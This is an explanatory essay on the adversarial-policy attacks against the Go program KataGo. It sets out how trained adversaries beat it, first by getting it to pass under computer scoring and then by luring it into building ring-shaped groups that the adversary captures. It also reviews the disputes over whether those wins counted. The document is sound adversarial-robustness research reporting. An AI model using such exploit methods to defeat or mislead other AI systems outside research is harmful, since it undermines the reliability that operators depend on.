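# Cyclic-Group Attacks on KataGo: Why the Wins Were Accepted as Genuine

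## Go, KataGo and the ways a win can be disputed

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go. David Wu released the first version in 2019, and in ordinary games it now plays far better than any human. In 2022 and 2023, researchers from MIT, UC Berkeley, the research organisation FAR AI and elsewhere trained other programs solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods that worked. In the passing attack, the opponent gets KataGo to pass while it is behind under the computer scoring rules. In the cyclic attack, the opponent gets KataGo to form a closed ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. People disputed the passing wins but widely accepted the cyclic wins as real defeats, partly because of how a game of Go ends and who decides the score.

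### Stones, liberties and capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 grid. The board starts empty and Black moves first. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be removed. Each player tries to finish with more of the board than the other. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one may start with a handicap of up to nine stones already on the board.

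A liberty is an empty point next to a stone along a grid line, not diagonally. A lone stone in the open has four liberties, and the rules of the American Go Association (AGA) (1991) give a maximum of three for a stone on the side and two for one in the corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a connected group and share their liberties. Two touching stones in open space have six liberties. Three stones in an L shape have seven rather than eight, because the point in the crook of the L touches two of the stones but counts only once.

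A group with no liberties comes off the board. Normally the opponent captures it by filling its last liberty. If a move takes the last liberty from groups on both sides, the opponent's stones come off first, which may give the mover's stones liberties again. The AGA forbids a move that would leave the mover's own group without liberties after any captures. Another rule forbids recreating an earlier board position, so two players cannot capture and recapture the same single stone forever (a situation called ko).

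Whether a group can survive depends mostly on eyes, which are empty points that the group encloses. Suppose White surrounds a black group that has a single one-point eye. White can fill all the outside liberties and then play in the eye, because that last move captures the group and leaves White's stone with liberties. A group with two separate eyes is safe from this because White would have to fill both, and a white stone in one eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye is open. Players call a group alive if it can avoid capture for good, and dead if it cannot. Calling a group dead is a prediction, so the group can stay on the board until the end of the game, since both players can see how the fight would go and neither bothers to play it out.

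### How people end a game, and how a computer does

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row normally end play. Under AGA rules, the players then try to agree which of the remaining stones could not have escaped capture, and they remove those stones as if they had been captured. If they disagree, play resumes, and the opponent of whoever passed last moves first. If both players then pass twice in succession without reaching agreement, every stone still on the board counts as alive.

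There are two ways to count. Area scoring gives a player one point for each living stone on the board and one for each empty point that only that player's stones surround. Territory scoring counts the surrounded empty points and subtracts the stones that the player has lost as prisoners. AGA rules make the two agree by a small piece of bookkeeping: a player who passes hands over a stone as a prisoner, and White must make the last move, so both sides have used up the same number of stones, *N*. A player's stones on the board then number *N* minus prisoners lost, and

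area = *N* + (territory − prisoners lost).

Since *N* is the same for both players, the margin between them is the same by either count.

White also receives komi, a fixed number of points to compensate for moving second. It usually includes a half point to prevent ties. Komi can decide a close game. If Black finishes with 184 points of area and White with 177, White wins by half a point with the AGA's komi of 7½, but Black wins by half a point with the 6½ used in Wang and colleagues' matches.

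People who understand the position and are reasonable can agree on which stones are dead, but relying on agreement is awkward for programs that play each other thousands of times with nobody watching. The Tromp-Taylor rules remove the need for it, because nobody has to judge which stones are alive. *The game of Go*, by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, reduces the whole game to ten short rules that rely mainly on one definition. A point *reaches* a colour if a path of adjacent points, all in the same state as the starting point, leads from it to a point of that colour. A stone that does not reach an empty point has no liberties and is removed. After two consecutive passes end the game, a player scores every point of her own colour and every empty point that reaches only her colour.

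The price is that dead stones count unless someone has actually captured them. Take a corner that Black has walled off, with twenty connected empty points and one hopeless white stone inside. Two people would agree that the stone is dead, remove it, and credit Black with 21 points. Under the bare Tromp-Taylor rules the stone stays. All twenty empty points now reach white as well as black, so they count for nobody, and White gets a point for the stone. The margin has moved by 22 points without any change on the board. Black can avoid this by capturing the stone before passing. Under area scoring the extra moves are free, because a black stone on a point of Black's territory is worth the same as the empty point was. (Under Japanese-style territory scoring they would cost Black points, which is one reason why human players like to settle such things by talking.)

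Tromp and Taylor allow for agreement in an optional amendment. After two passes, the players may agree which points to clear of stones, and the game ends with the board as it stands only after four passes. Taylor describes the ten core rules as what a computer or a game theorist needs, and attributes the option to agree to human convenience and impatience.

*KataGo's Supported Go Rules*, the program's rulebook, supports both area and territory scoring, and neither includes a discussion between the players about which stones are dead. With area scoring, the program counts the board after the final passes. With territory scoring, the game continues through two "cleanup" phases, in which players can capture dead stones without losing points. The rulebook also defines a very strict form of life, calling a group "pass-alive" if the opponent could not capture it even with an unlimited run of consecutive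 moves.

Wang and colleagues ran their matches under Tromp-Taylor rules with one modification based on this idea. Before counting, the software removes enemy stones from areas that pass-alive groups securely hold. It does this in fewer cases than human players would, because every group bordering the area must be pass-alive and all points inside, except at most one, must touch such a group. A roomy corner like the one above would usually fail the second condition, so the white stone would stay.

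### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, including a pass. The value head gives an estimate of the chance of winning. (Other outputs predict things like who will own each point at the end. They speed up training and play no part in choosing moves.)

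The search is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current board and walks down through the positions already in the tree. Where it is KataGo's turn, at a position *x*, the walk goes to the move *c* with the highest value of

V(*c*) + α · π(*c*) · √(S(*x*) − 1) / (1 + S(*c*)).

V(*c*) is the average of the value head's estimates over everything explored so far beneath *c*, and π(*c*) is the policy head's probability for the move. S is the number of positions explored in a branch, and α is a constant that controls how much the search explores. On the opponent's turn, the program subtracts the bonus and follows the move with the lowest total. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it, and updates the averages above it.

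In a made-up example, α is 1 and S(*x*) is 101, so the square root is 10. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.50 and 59 explored positions, which gives 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/60 = 0.60. Move B has a policy probability of 0.02, an average value of 0.45 and one explored position, which gives 0.45 + 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.55. The search explores A next because its total is higher. The search can still explore a move with a very low policy probability, but only after a delay, and further exploration of that move will also be delayed unless its first few evaluations are good.

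The search budget is the number of visits, or search steps, per move. After searching, the program samples its move, strongly favoring the branch it explored most. Playing "without search" means taking the move directly from the policy head. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move.

KataGo trains by playing games against itself with the same network and search. The policy head learns to predict the result of the search, which is usually better than the head's initial prediction, and the value head learns to predict who won. The improved network then plays the next games. Komi and the details of the rules vary from game to game, and the network receives the rule settings as part of its input.

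"KataGo" therefore refers to a long series of networks. The version in Wu's 2019 paper had trained for 513 GPU-days (days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip) and beat two other superhuman programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The strongest network at the time of the attacks had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days. Its weights stayed fixed during the matches, so KataGo could not learn from a loss before the next game.

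### From preprint to conference paper

Wang and colleagues' first preprint, posted in November 2022, contained only the passing attack. They then gave KataGo a hard-coded restriction on passing, the pass-alive defence, and trained a new adversary against the restricted program. The new adversary found the cyclic attack. By 15 December 2022, Wu was adding positions with ring-shaped groups to KataGo's training, some weeks before the attack appeared in the paper.

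FAR AI's page for the version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with the cyclic attack is dated 8 January 2023. Its abstract gives a win rate above 77% against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. Later versions give more than 97%, because the team had by then trained a stronger adversary against victims with more visits.

The news reached the general press in February. According to Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, the Financial Times reported on the 18th that Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of the paper's authors, had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. The games may have been played earlier, since *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023) places Pelrine's defeat of KataGo in 2022.

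The conference version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2023. A follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, came out in June 2024 and reports attacks on retrained versions of KataGo.

### Grounds for disputing a win

A weaker player sometimes beats a stronger one, and the win still counts. Someone who disputes a win must instead argue that it should not count as a defeat of that opponent at that game. Five such objections matter for KataGo.

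The simplest way to dispute a win is to claim that the winner did something illegal. Few moves in Go are illegal, and the AGA's remedy is mild, since the player takes the illegal move back and it counts as a pass. With programs, the worry is more about interference from outside the game. In a 2022 experiment by Lan and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues discuss, adding two chosen moves to a position made KataGo play badly at 50 visits or fewer. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose the opponent's moves could simply make it resign. Their own adversaries could only place stones or pass.

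A win can also be legal but rest on a scoring convention that the loser did not seem to be playing for. In the standard example, the walled-off corner, Black loses 22 points under the formal count, yet most Go players would say that Black owned the corner and White exploited a technicality. One can reply that a game is defined by its rules, so a player who has agreed to a formal count should play for it. The strength of this reply depends on which rules the loser was actually trained or set up to follow, which can at least be looked up for a program.

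A win can also be disputed because of how the losing program was set up. A program's strength depends heavily on its visits, so a win against KataGo with search switched off might be weak evidence about KataGo as people normally use it. A win against an early network from the training series would raise the same doubt, as would a win against a version that the challengers had altered themselves. The challengers added the pass-alive defence, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether it introduced the weakness that the second adversary exploited.

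Even a win against a program at full strength might depend on a flaw specific to one version of it. A programming error or an oddity in one network could let an opponent win repeatedly until the next release. A long winning record alone does not rule this out, because a program that always answers the same moves in the same way could lose the same game a hundred times. Changing the opening moves, changing the network, and trying the same strategy on programs written by other people all help test this objection.

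The last ground for disputing a win is computer help, which applies mainly to human winners. Tromp and Taylor leave "getting unfair advice" out of their rules, as a matter for tournament regulations. Press accounts of Pelrine's games gave different impressions of the help he had. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* said he "had a bit of help", meaning that a program had found the plan of attack beforehand. The news text relayed by Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* said he played "without direct computer support". Both can be true, since the first is about preparation and the second is about the games themselves. Players have long prepared with books and teachers, and now also use programs. Few people would take away a win for that, but a program that suggested moves during the game would be a reason to dispute the result.

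The adversary programs raise a version of the same question. Wang and colleagues gave them grey-box access, so they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They used this access in training and also during play, which a human opponent at the board cannot do. When an adversary searched ahead, it took KataGo's likely replies from KataGo's own policy head.

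## The earlier passing attack and the objection to its wins

The passing attack exploits the way the Tromp-Taylor rules count uncaptured dead stones. In their first preprint, Wang and colleagues presented the results as wins over a program at the level of a top professional. Many Go players looked at the final boards and concluded that KataGo had won.

### How the adversary wins

The sample games in FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* follow one pattern. The adversary walls off a corner and keeps KataGo's stones out of it, while KataGo takes the rest of the board, which is much larger. The adversary also places stones in KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture most of them. KataGo passes without capturing all of them. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and the software scores the board as it stands.

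A made-up position shows how the count changes the winner. The adversary, playing Black, has placed 61 stones, and KataGo, playing White, has placed 60. Neither has captured any stones. Black's corner contains 36 black stones and 40 empty points. The other 25 black stones are scattered across White's area, which also has 200 empty points. Every connected region of empty points in that area touches at least one black stone. White passes, then Black passes.

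| | Count between people | Tromp-Taylor count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black's stones | 36 | 61 |
| Black's territory | 40 | 40 |
| **Black's total** | 76 | 101 |
| White's stones | 60 | 60 |
| White's territory | 225 | 0 |
| Komi | 6½ | 6½ |
| **White's total** | 291½ | 66½ |
| Winner | White by 215½ | Black by 34½ |

Two human players would remove the 25 stray Black stones and give White those points along with the 200 empty ones. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, these stones stay on the board, so the empty points connect to stones of both colours and count for neither player.

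Because the players take turns, their stones almost cancel out in the score when nobody has captured anything. Once White's empty points count for nothing, Black only needs enough empty points in the corner to overcome komi, and six would have been enough here. If White had put one hopeless stone in Black's corner instead of passing, and both players had then passed, the corner's empty points would also have counted for nobody and White would have won by the komi.

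Wang and colleagues' matches included an exception for pass-alive areas, but it did not prevent KataGo's losses in these games because its groups were too loose to qualify.

### The record without search

The best passing adversary, using 600 visits, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Wang and colleagues estimate that training it took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. A team member whose level was below 20 kyu (a beginner's grade) won both games against it overwhelmingly.

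The team then looked at a separate sample of 250 games to find out what KataGo's network was estimating when it passed. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three without passing. After KataGo's last move in each game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games. The network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average when KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The made-up position would produce this gap. KataGo's prediction roughly matched how a person would judge the board, but it was wrong about the count that would decide the game.

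A neural network can learn to judge these positions. The adversary's value head, which trained on them, estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, and the adversary won 98.8% of the games in the sample. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network misjudged the positions because such games look very different from the ones it plays against itself.

The team also tried attacks that involved no learning. One of them plays random legal moves around the outer edge of the board. As White, it beat the strongest KataGo network without search in 45% of games. An older KataGo network lost every game both to this attack and to an opponent that played at random. These results weaken the case for calling the passing attack a sophisticated discovery, but the simple attacks usually won only because of komi and almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often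 by more than 50 points.

### What a little search does

The adversary had trained only against KataGo without search, and its wins mostly disappeared once KataGo used search. With its ordinary method of play, which takes KataGo's likely replies from the policy head, the adversary won all 160 test games against KataGo without search, but only 15.3% of games when KataGo searched with 8 visits per move.

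That method underestimates an opponent that searches, so Wang and colleagues tried one that takes more computation. Each time the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it simulated a KataGo search to predict the reply. This multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search. It raised the win rate to 87.8% when KataGo used 8 visits, but the rate fell to 8% at 16 visits, and the adversary could not win at 32 or more. Giving the adversary more visits with the ordinary method did not help either.

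If KataGo's search considers a pass by the opponent after its own pass, it reaches a finished game and finds that passing loses. At that point the rules determine the winner, so the search doesn't rely on the value head's estimate. With very few visits, the search may never reach that position, because the policy head gives little weight to the moves that would expose the mistake.

Thirty-two visits is a quarter of the 128 at which the team later estimated KataGo to be superhuman. A search that small takes almost no time. One critic on Reddit reported getting about 200 visits a second from an ordinary gaming graphics card.

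The abstract of the first preprint made a stronger claim, a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman" (64 visits). *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a workshop abstract by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, gave a rate of more than 80%. After the Reddit user xutw21 posted the preprint's abstract to a machine-learning forum, Adam Gleave, one of the two lead authors, said there that the rate dropped to 10% beyond 100 visits. In the final version of the paper, the passing attack won no games at 32 visits or more, so the claim about near-superhuman play no longer held for this attack.

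David Wu, KataGo's creator, seems to have run into the same problem early on. According to a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, Wu said on a Discord server that he could reproduce the mistake with the policy head alone, but that even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes. The commenter added that Wu thought a bug in KataGo's code for playing matches against itself was a plausible explanation. This account is second-hand and doesn't quite fit the 87.8% at 8 visits, but it is closer to the final figures than to the first ones. Wang and colleagues list Wu among those who independently confirmed the weakness itself.

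### The case against counting the wins

Most of the early critics based their arguments on the final board. In the discussion under xutw21's post, the user ThatSpysASpy wrote, "The pass is correct, and Katago wins this game with the maximum score possible." Another imagined telling the opponent, "come on, those stones are dead, we both know it", and playing on if the opponent disagreed. A player who gave their rank as 6 dan, a strong amateur grade, had never heard of the ruleset and called the work "completely worthless research". The user picardythird objected to the claim that Tromp-Taylor was the standard for evaluating Go programs, because Chinese and Japanese rules are far more common. The same user compared the preprint to "a full research paper about a bug report".

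These critics have a good point about ordinary Go. In a game between people, White would have no reason to capture the strays unless Black disputed their status, and White could still capture them then. White's pass is reasonable when the players can resolve such a dispute, but these games were scored automatically, which gave KataGo no chance to do so.

Some critics went further and said that KataGo had learned a different ruleset, which would have settled the matter in their favour had it been true. The claim was a natural one because Wu's 2019 paper describes self-play as using Tromp-Taylor rules "modified to not require capturing stones within pass-alive territory", which a Go player could easily take to mean that KataGo never had to capture dead stones in its own territory.

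A better version of the objection concerns what KataGo could have learned from its training, even though it trained on the right rules. A user called Background-Try3987 argued that the losing side in KataGo's training games keeps playing until there is nowhere left to play, so most dead stones have been captured before scoring. The network would then rarely see a large area full of uncaptured stray stones at the end of a game. Another user, ummicantthinkof1, added that search might preserve this gap. If KataGo considers the trick during training and its search finds the refutation, KataGo never plays that line, so the policy head never learns the refutation from a finished game. The program would then be safe with search on but vulnerable with it off, when it relies on the policy head alone.

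This seems to me the strongest form of the case, because it does not depend on a mistake about the rules.

A commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* made a similar point by describing a road covered in realistic dummies of children, with a real child here and there. A tired driver going by instinct will eventually hit a real child, while an alert driver who checks will not. Few people would redesign driving lessons around that road, and the commenter saw no more reason to redesign KataGo's training.

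Another commenter in the thread, ChristianKl, thought KataGo deserved credit, arguing that "KataGo aligns with human values" because it plays the game people care about even where a technical rule would penalize it.

Wu, replying publicly under xutw21's post, did not challenge the scoring. He called the work "overall good/interesting research" but objected to the description of KataGo at 64 visits as near-superhuman. He wrote that the description might be fair in positions like those from self-play, but these positions were nothing like them, and a program with barely enough search for familiar positions should need more for strange ones. He noted that self-play was using 1,500 visits per move at the time, and that serious matches use millions or tens of millions.

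Wu, who had the most obvious reason to defend KataGo, also accepted that its network had blind spots, and he thought Go players already knew about the general problem. His example was the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern that several programs of KataGo's type misjudged badly enough for well-prepared people to exploit. KataGo handled it only because its developers had added training on hand-picked variations. Wu disputed how much a win at low search could show about the full program.

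### What the authors' reply settles

Gleave answered many of the critics directly. In the discussion under xutw21's post, he explained that KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, and that Wu's paper had used Tromp-Taylor rules both to train KataGo and to test it against other programs. The adversary ran on a copy of KataGo's code with the scoring unchanged. The exception for pass-alive territory came from KataGo's own self-play settings and is too narrow to have given KataGo the disputed areas even in training.

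KataGo also has options that make it pass earlier, for the convenience of human opponents, but the team had switched them off. Wang and colleagues describe how the same beginner who had beaten the adversary tried to copy its strategy by hand and could not beat KataGo with the settings used in the paper. With these friendly passing options switched on, the beginner won by 18½ points against a KataGo bot without search on the Go server KGS. The complaint about a technicality fits that game very well, but it fits the paper's own games less well because the options were off.

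On LessWrong, Tony Wang, the other lead author, conceded that the adversary "wins via a technicality" but added that "it was a technicality that KataGo was trained to be aware of". His best evidence was that KataGo stopped passing when given more search, under the same rules and with the same network. If it had been playing for the human count, more search would have given it no reason to stop. The pass was therefore a mistake by the standard of KataGo's own search, which is hard to reconcile with ChristianKl's reading.

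This persuaded some of the critics. One commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, who had blamed the scoring system, later wrote "my original claim is wrong". Kellin Pelrine, who later joined the team and beat KataGo by hand, was also sceptical at first, suspecting that the attack had more to do with the documentation of the rules than with the model. After a long exchange with Gleave under xutw21's post, he agreed that there was "something more than just an exploit against the rules going on". He had also noticed positions in which two moves in a row by the adversary would have captured something and changed which groups a person would call alive, so some of KataGo's territory was less settled than the critics had assumed.

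The reply doesn't answer the complaint about search. The experiment that shows the pass is a real mistake strengthens that complaint, because it also shows that KataGo stops making the mistake with far less search than it normally uses. Gleave accepted that the criticism was fair, but pointed out that some bots on KGS play without search and still beat strong players. The team estimated that KataGo without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. That makes it a serious opponent but not a superhuman one, so beating it could not count as beating a superhuman program.

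The reply also does not change how the games look to a Go player. Gleave said he understood why they looked artificial and that it was reasonable to find the attack a little contrived. He was interested in why self-play had left the weakness there at all. That is a sensible research question, and the passing wins are decent evidence on it, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone had beaten KataGo at Go as people understand the game.

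### The pass-alive defence

Wang and colleagues next changed KataGo to prevent this mistake. After the search finishes, the pass-alive defence sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves left or all of its legal moves lie inside its own pass-alive territory. KataGo therefore has to keep playing until it has captured the strays or secured the area around them firmly enough that the software will remove them. In the made-up position, White would have to keep playing and could clear the 25 black stones before the count.

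The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the defended program and all 1,600 in another test without search. Because the defense affects only passing, these results also confirm that early passing had caused the program's losses.

The defence made KataGo slightly weaker. The defended program won 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary version when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The defence also makes KataGo play on in games that are clearly over, which is tiresome for a human opponent.

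A more serious problem comes up in seki, a standoff in which neither player wants to move first. In Wang and colleagues' example, two empty points lie between opposing groups in a corner, and whoever plays on one of them lets the opponent play on the other and capture. Black is ahead and should pass. Ordinary KataGo passes at 128 visits and wins by 8½ points. The defended version is not allowed to pass, so it plays on one of the two points, has its stones captured, and loses the game by 25½ points.

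The team found this flaw when it trained an adversary that started from an early KataGo network. That adversary beat the defended program by repeatedly setting up seki positions, but it lost to unmodified KataGo. Any new attack therefore needed testing against unmodified KataGo as well. The team repeated its training against the defended program from a random starting network, and the cyclic attack that emerged also beat unmodified KataGo.

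## How the cyclic attack captures a group under ordinary rules

The cyclic attack ends in an ordinary capture. The adversary surrounds a large ring of KataGo's stones, fills the ring's last liberty and takes the stones off the board. Because this happens before scoring, nobody has to decide whether those stones were dead.

### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary learned by playing against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues trained it only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than copy it. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's strongest network, and its weights started at random values. The team couldn't start from KataGo's weights because they had assumed only grey-box access. They also thought a random start would make the training more likely to find weaknesses,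 whereas a copy of KataGo might just have become a stronger Go player.

An untrained adversary loses to KataGo almost every time, so the team began with easier opponents, starting with a very early KataGo network without search. Once the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network, and it went through eleven of them before it had beaten the strongest one without search. The team then raised KataGo's search budget in steps up to 131,072 visits per move. From 2 visits upwards, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before each step. KataGo had the pass-alive defence throughout.

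Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the team's estimate for KataGo's training. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but the later ones took a lot of computing because KataGo was searching so heavily. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

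Fourteen per cent is a lot of computing, but the adversary did not win by being the better Go player, which would have weakened the result. The team let the public play the finished adversary on the Go server KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade.

A more reasonable objection is that KataGo was frozen, so it couldn't adapt as a person would after losing the same way ten times. But people normally run KataGo as a released network that doesn't learn between games, so the matches tested the program they actually use. Because the network didn't change, though, a thousand wins may all come from the same weakness.

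During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass. It used KataGo's network to guess KataGo's replies, but the guesses did not account for KataGo's search, so they were often wrong when KataGo used thousands of visits. The adversary itself used only 600 visits.

The adversary learned another way to capture large groups before it found the ring. A Go expert on the team looked at games sampled at intervals during training and saw no consistent plan in the early ones. Later, the adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could have captured at once. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and then lose both groups. By about halfway through training, the adversary had mostly switched to rings. In the sampled games, every win against a defended KataGo came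 from a capture that KataGo had misjudged, and KataGo never lost just by playing too cautiously.

### How a ring runs out of liberties

A ring of stones has liberties both outside and inside, and an attacker has to fill both to capture it. In FAR AI's short description of the attack, the adversary forms a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's encircling stones. Wang and colleagues add that the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

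Most players would call the small inner group dead, since KataGo's stones enclose it and it has no room for two eyes. Until KataGo captures it, though, the inner stones take up space where the ring could otherwise make eyes, and they cover some of the ring's liberties. One user in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server (OGS) forum, worked this out from the published games. The user suggested giving the inner group plenty of space, so that capturing it would take a long time, and filling the ring's liberties from outside in the meantime.

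Once the adversary closes the outer wall, KataGo's ring and the adversary's inner group are both surrounded, and neither has two eyes. The result depends on which side can capture first. Suppose Black owns the ring and needs four more moves to capture the inner group, while White needs three to capture the ring. Even if Black moves first, White's third move captures the ring while Black is still one move short. If both sides need three moves, whoever plays first wins.

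KataGo can usually save the ring before it is captured by capturing the inner group early, capturing some of the stones in the outer wall, or connecting the ring to a group that is already safe. It tends to have many turns to do this, but it often plays elsewhere because its network incorrectly evaluates whether ring-shaped groups are safe.

The team's expert also looked at ten games that the adversary lost to the defended program at 1,600 visits. In every one, KataGo had formed a ring or come within one stone of it. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but let KataGo save it. In some of these positions the adversary seems to have waited because it expected KataGo not to defend, the sort of mistake that comes from ignoring an opponent's search. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the wall or connected to another group.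 These moves don't show that KataGo had seen the danger, since a player far ahead might have made them anyway to tidy up the position.

### One game, from the opening to the count

Wang and colleagues follow one game in detail, with notes by Kellin Pelrine. According to *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, KataGo played Black with the pass-alive defence and 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White with 600 visits. This adversary was a slightly earlier version than the one in the main results.

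White's opening was poor. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, and Pelrine also notes that a person in a high-level match would have had a large advantage from there.

At move 20, White started to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal judgment these stones were dead. White played most of its other moves on the second and third lines from the edge, which gave KataGo the rest of the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that these moves helped White, although they also look weak. KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could leave many of White's later moves there unanswered, and for a long time this was sensible.

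At move 74, White began to use the apparently dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, White surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, while KataGo connected them into a group that formed a closed loop. The group was not connected to the rest of KataGo's stones.

KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine's notes mark one point that would have done it and describe such moves as trivial for any human of KataGo's usual strength. Even someone with a few months' experience might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that the ring could not escape. (The paper's text at one point gives move 189 to the adversary, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves in an even game, and the caption to the diagram treats the move as KataGo's mistake.)

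The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover. According to the notes, a human player could not have recovered either. White won by 83½ points. If every point on the board counted for one side or the other, White had 219 points and Black had 142.

This is a single game that the team chose as a typical example, but the full record is public, so any strong player can check the claim about move 189.

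### What the capture does to the score

A made-up game shows why the method of counting makes so little difference here. KataGo is Black and would have 220 of the 361 points if the game stopped now, while White would have 141. Komi of 6½ brings White to 147½, so Black leads by 72½. White then captures a ring, and 60 points go from Black to White. Black now has 160 points and White has 207½ with komi, so White wins by 47½.

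Each point that changes hands moves the margin by two, because Black loses it and White gains it, so the 60 points move the margin by 120. White wins only if the capture is worth more than half of Black's lead. A capture worth 36 points would leave Black ahead by half a point, and one worth 37 would put White ahead by 1½.

Suppose the players use territory scoring instead, and the 60 points consist of 40 black stones in the ring, 12 white stones inside it and 8 empty points. Before the capture, everyone would treat the white stones as dead. Black would have 20 points of territory (the 8 empty points and the 12 under the dead stones) and 12 prisoners. After the capture, White would have 48 empty points and 40 prisoners.

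| The 60 points in question | Area scoring | Territory scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the capture | Black +60 | Black +32 |
| After the capture | White +60 | White +88 |
| Change in the margin | 120 | 120 |

The two methods divide the region differently but give the same total change. White also needs some moves to fill the ring's outside liberties, and under territory scoring, playing a stone in one's own territory loses a point. As long as both players keep moving, Black must also play a stone somewhere each time, so these losses largely cancel. White's final margin would be within a point of 47½ by either method. In the made-up passing game, by contrast, the human and computer counts differed by 250 points and gave different winners.

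Changing komi would not help KataGo either. White would win this game with no komi at all, by 41 points.

The margins in real games are often wider. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, lists ten games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them by 47½ to 133½ points, seven by more than 100, and lost the other two by 155½ and 231½. The losses are so large because the adversary gives up most of the board while it sets the trap, and it has little left if the ring escapes.

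### With and without the pass-alive defence

The main results come from two series of games at 4,096 visits per move, 32 times the number at which the team estimates KataGo becomes superhuman.

| KataGo at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins | Games | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the pass-alive defence | 1,007 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Without it | 973 | 1,000 | 97.3% |

The first series shows that the adversary can win without KataGo passing early, because the defence prevents KataGo from doing so. But the defence also makes KataGo blunder in seki, and another adversary had already won that way. The first series alone would therefore leave a serious doubt about whether the adversary was only exploiting a flaw the team had introduced.

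The second series removes this doubt, because the ordinary KataGo can pass in a seki. If the defence had caused the losses, the adversary should have done much worse without it. The adversary did slightly better, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The second series alone would also leave a doubt, since the ordinary KataGo can pass too early.

Other results largely rule out a combination of the two objections, in which the adversary won through seki in one series and through early passes in the other. The passing attack had stopped working far below 4,096 visits, and the adversary that relied on seki had lost to the ordinary program. Wang and colleagues also checked that the cyclic adversary was not winning any games with the passing attack.

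Results on smaller boards link the wins to the ring. The team ran the cyclic adversary against the ordinary KataGo, at 8,192 visits, on boards from 7×7 to 19×19. It built rings only on boards of 12×12 or larger, and it won only on those boards. The passing adversary, playing against KataGo without search, won on every board size.

KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning also differed between the two attacks. In the passing games, they were still wrong after its last move. *Game analysis* includes a cyclic-attack game in which the ordinary KataGo, with 4,096 visits, lost a ring at move 273. During a ko fight before the capture, its estimate swung from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, back above 99% at move 254, and below 1% again at move 272. After the capture, the estimate stayed below 1% until the game ended 74 moves later, when KataGo lost by 140½ points. By then, KataGo's estimate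 and the computer count both gave the same winner as any human onlooker would have.

The change in method seems to have affected how Go players received the work. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one user wrote, "they not allowed Kata to pass, after that result became more interesting". Another said that the team had mostly deserved the harsh criticism of its first version, and called the update "like a redemption story". A third accepted the wins as genuine but objected to the word "reliably", because the adversary's win rate was then 72.6% at 2,048 visits.

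### The rules in these games

For the cyclic games, Wang and colleagues kept the same modified Tromp-Taylor rules. KataGo met these rules in training at least as often as any other configuration, though Wu put their share at only a few per cent, or perhaps 10 to 20% if one ignores small differences that should not matter here. The modification does not affect a ring that has already been captured. A commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* points out that the modified and unmodified versions lead to the same play and the same scores except when passing is involved.

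The earlier complaint about an unfamiliar ruleset is much weaker when the attack doesn't rely on passing, at least if the comparison is with Chinese rules. The notes to KataGo's opening books describe Tromp-Taylor as strategically the same as Chinese rules, apart from a stricter ban on repeating positions and a few rare oddities.

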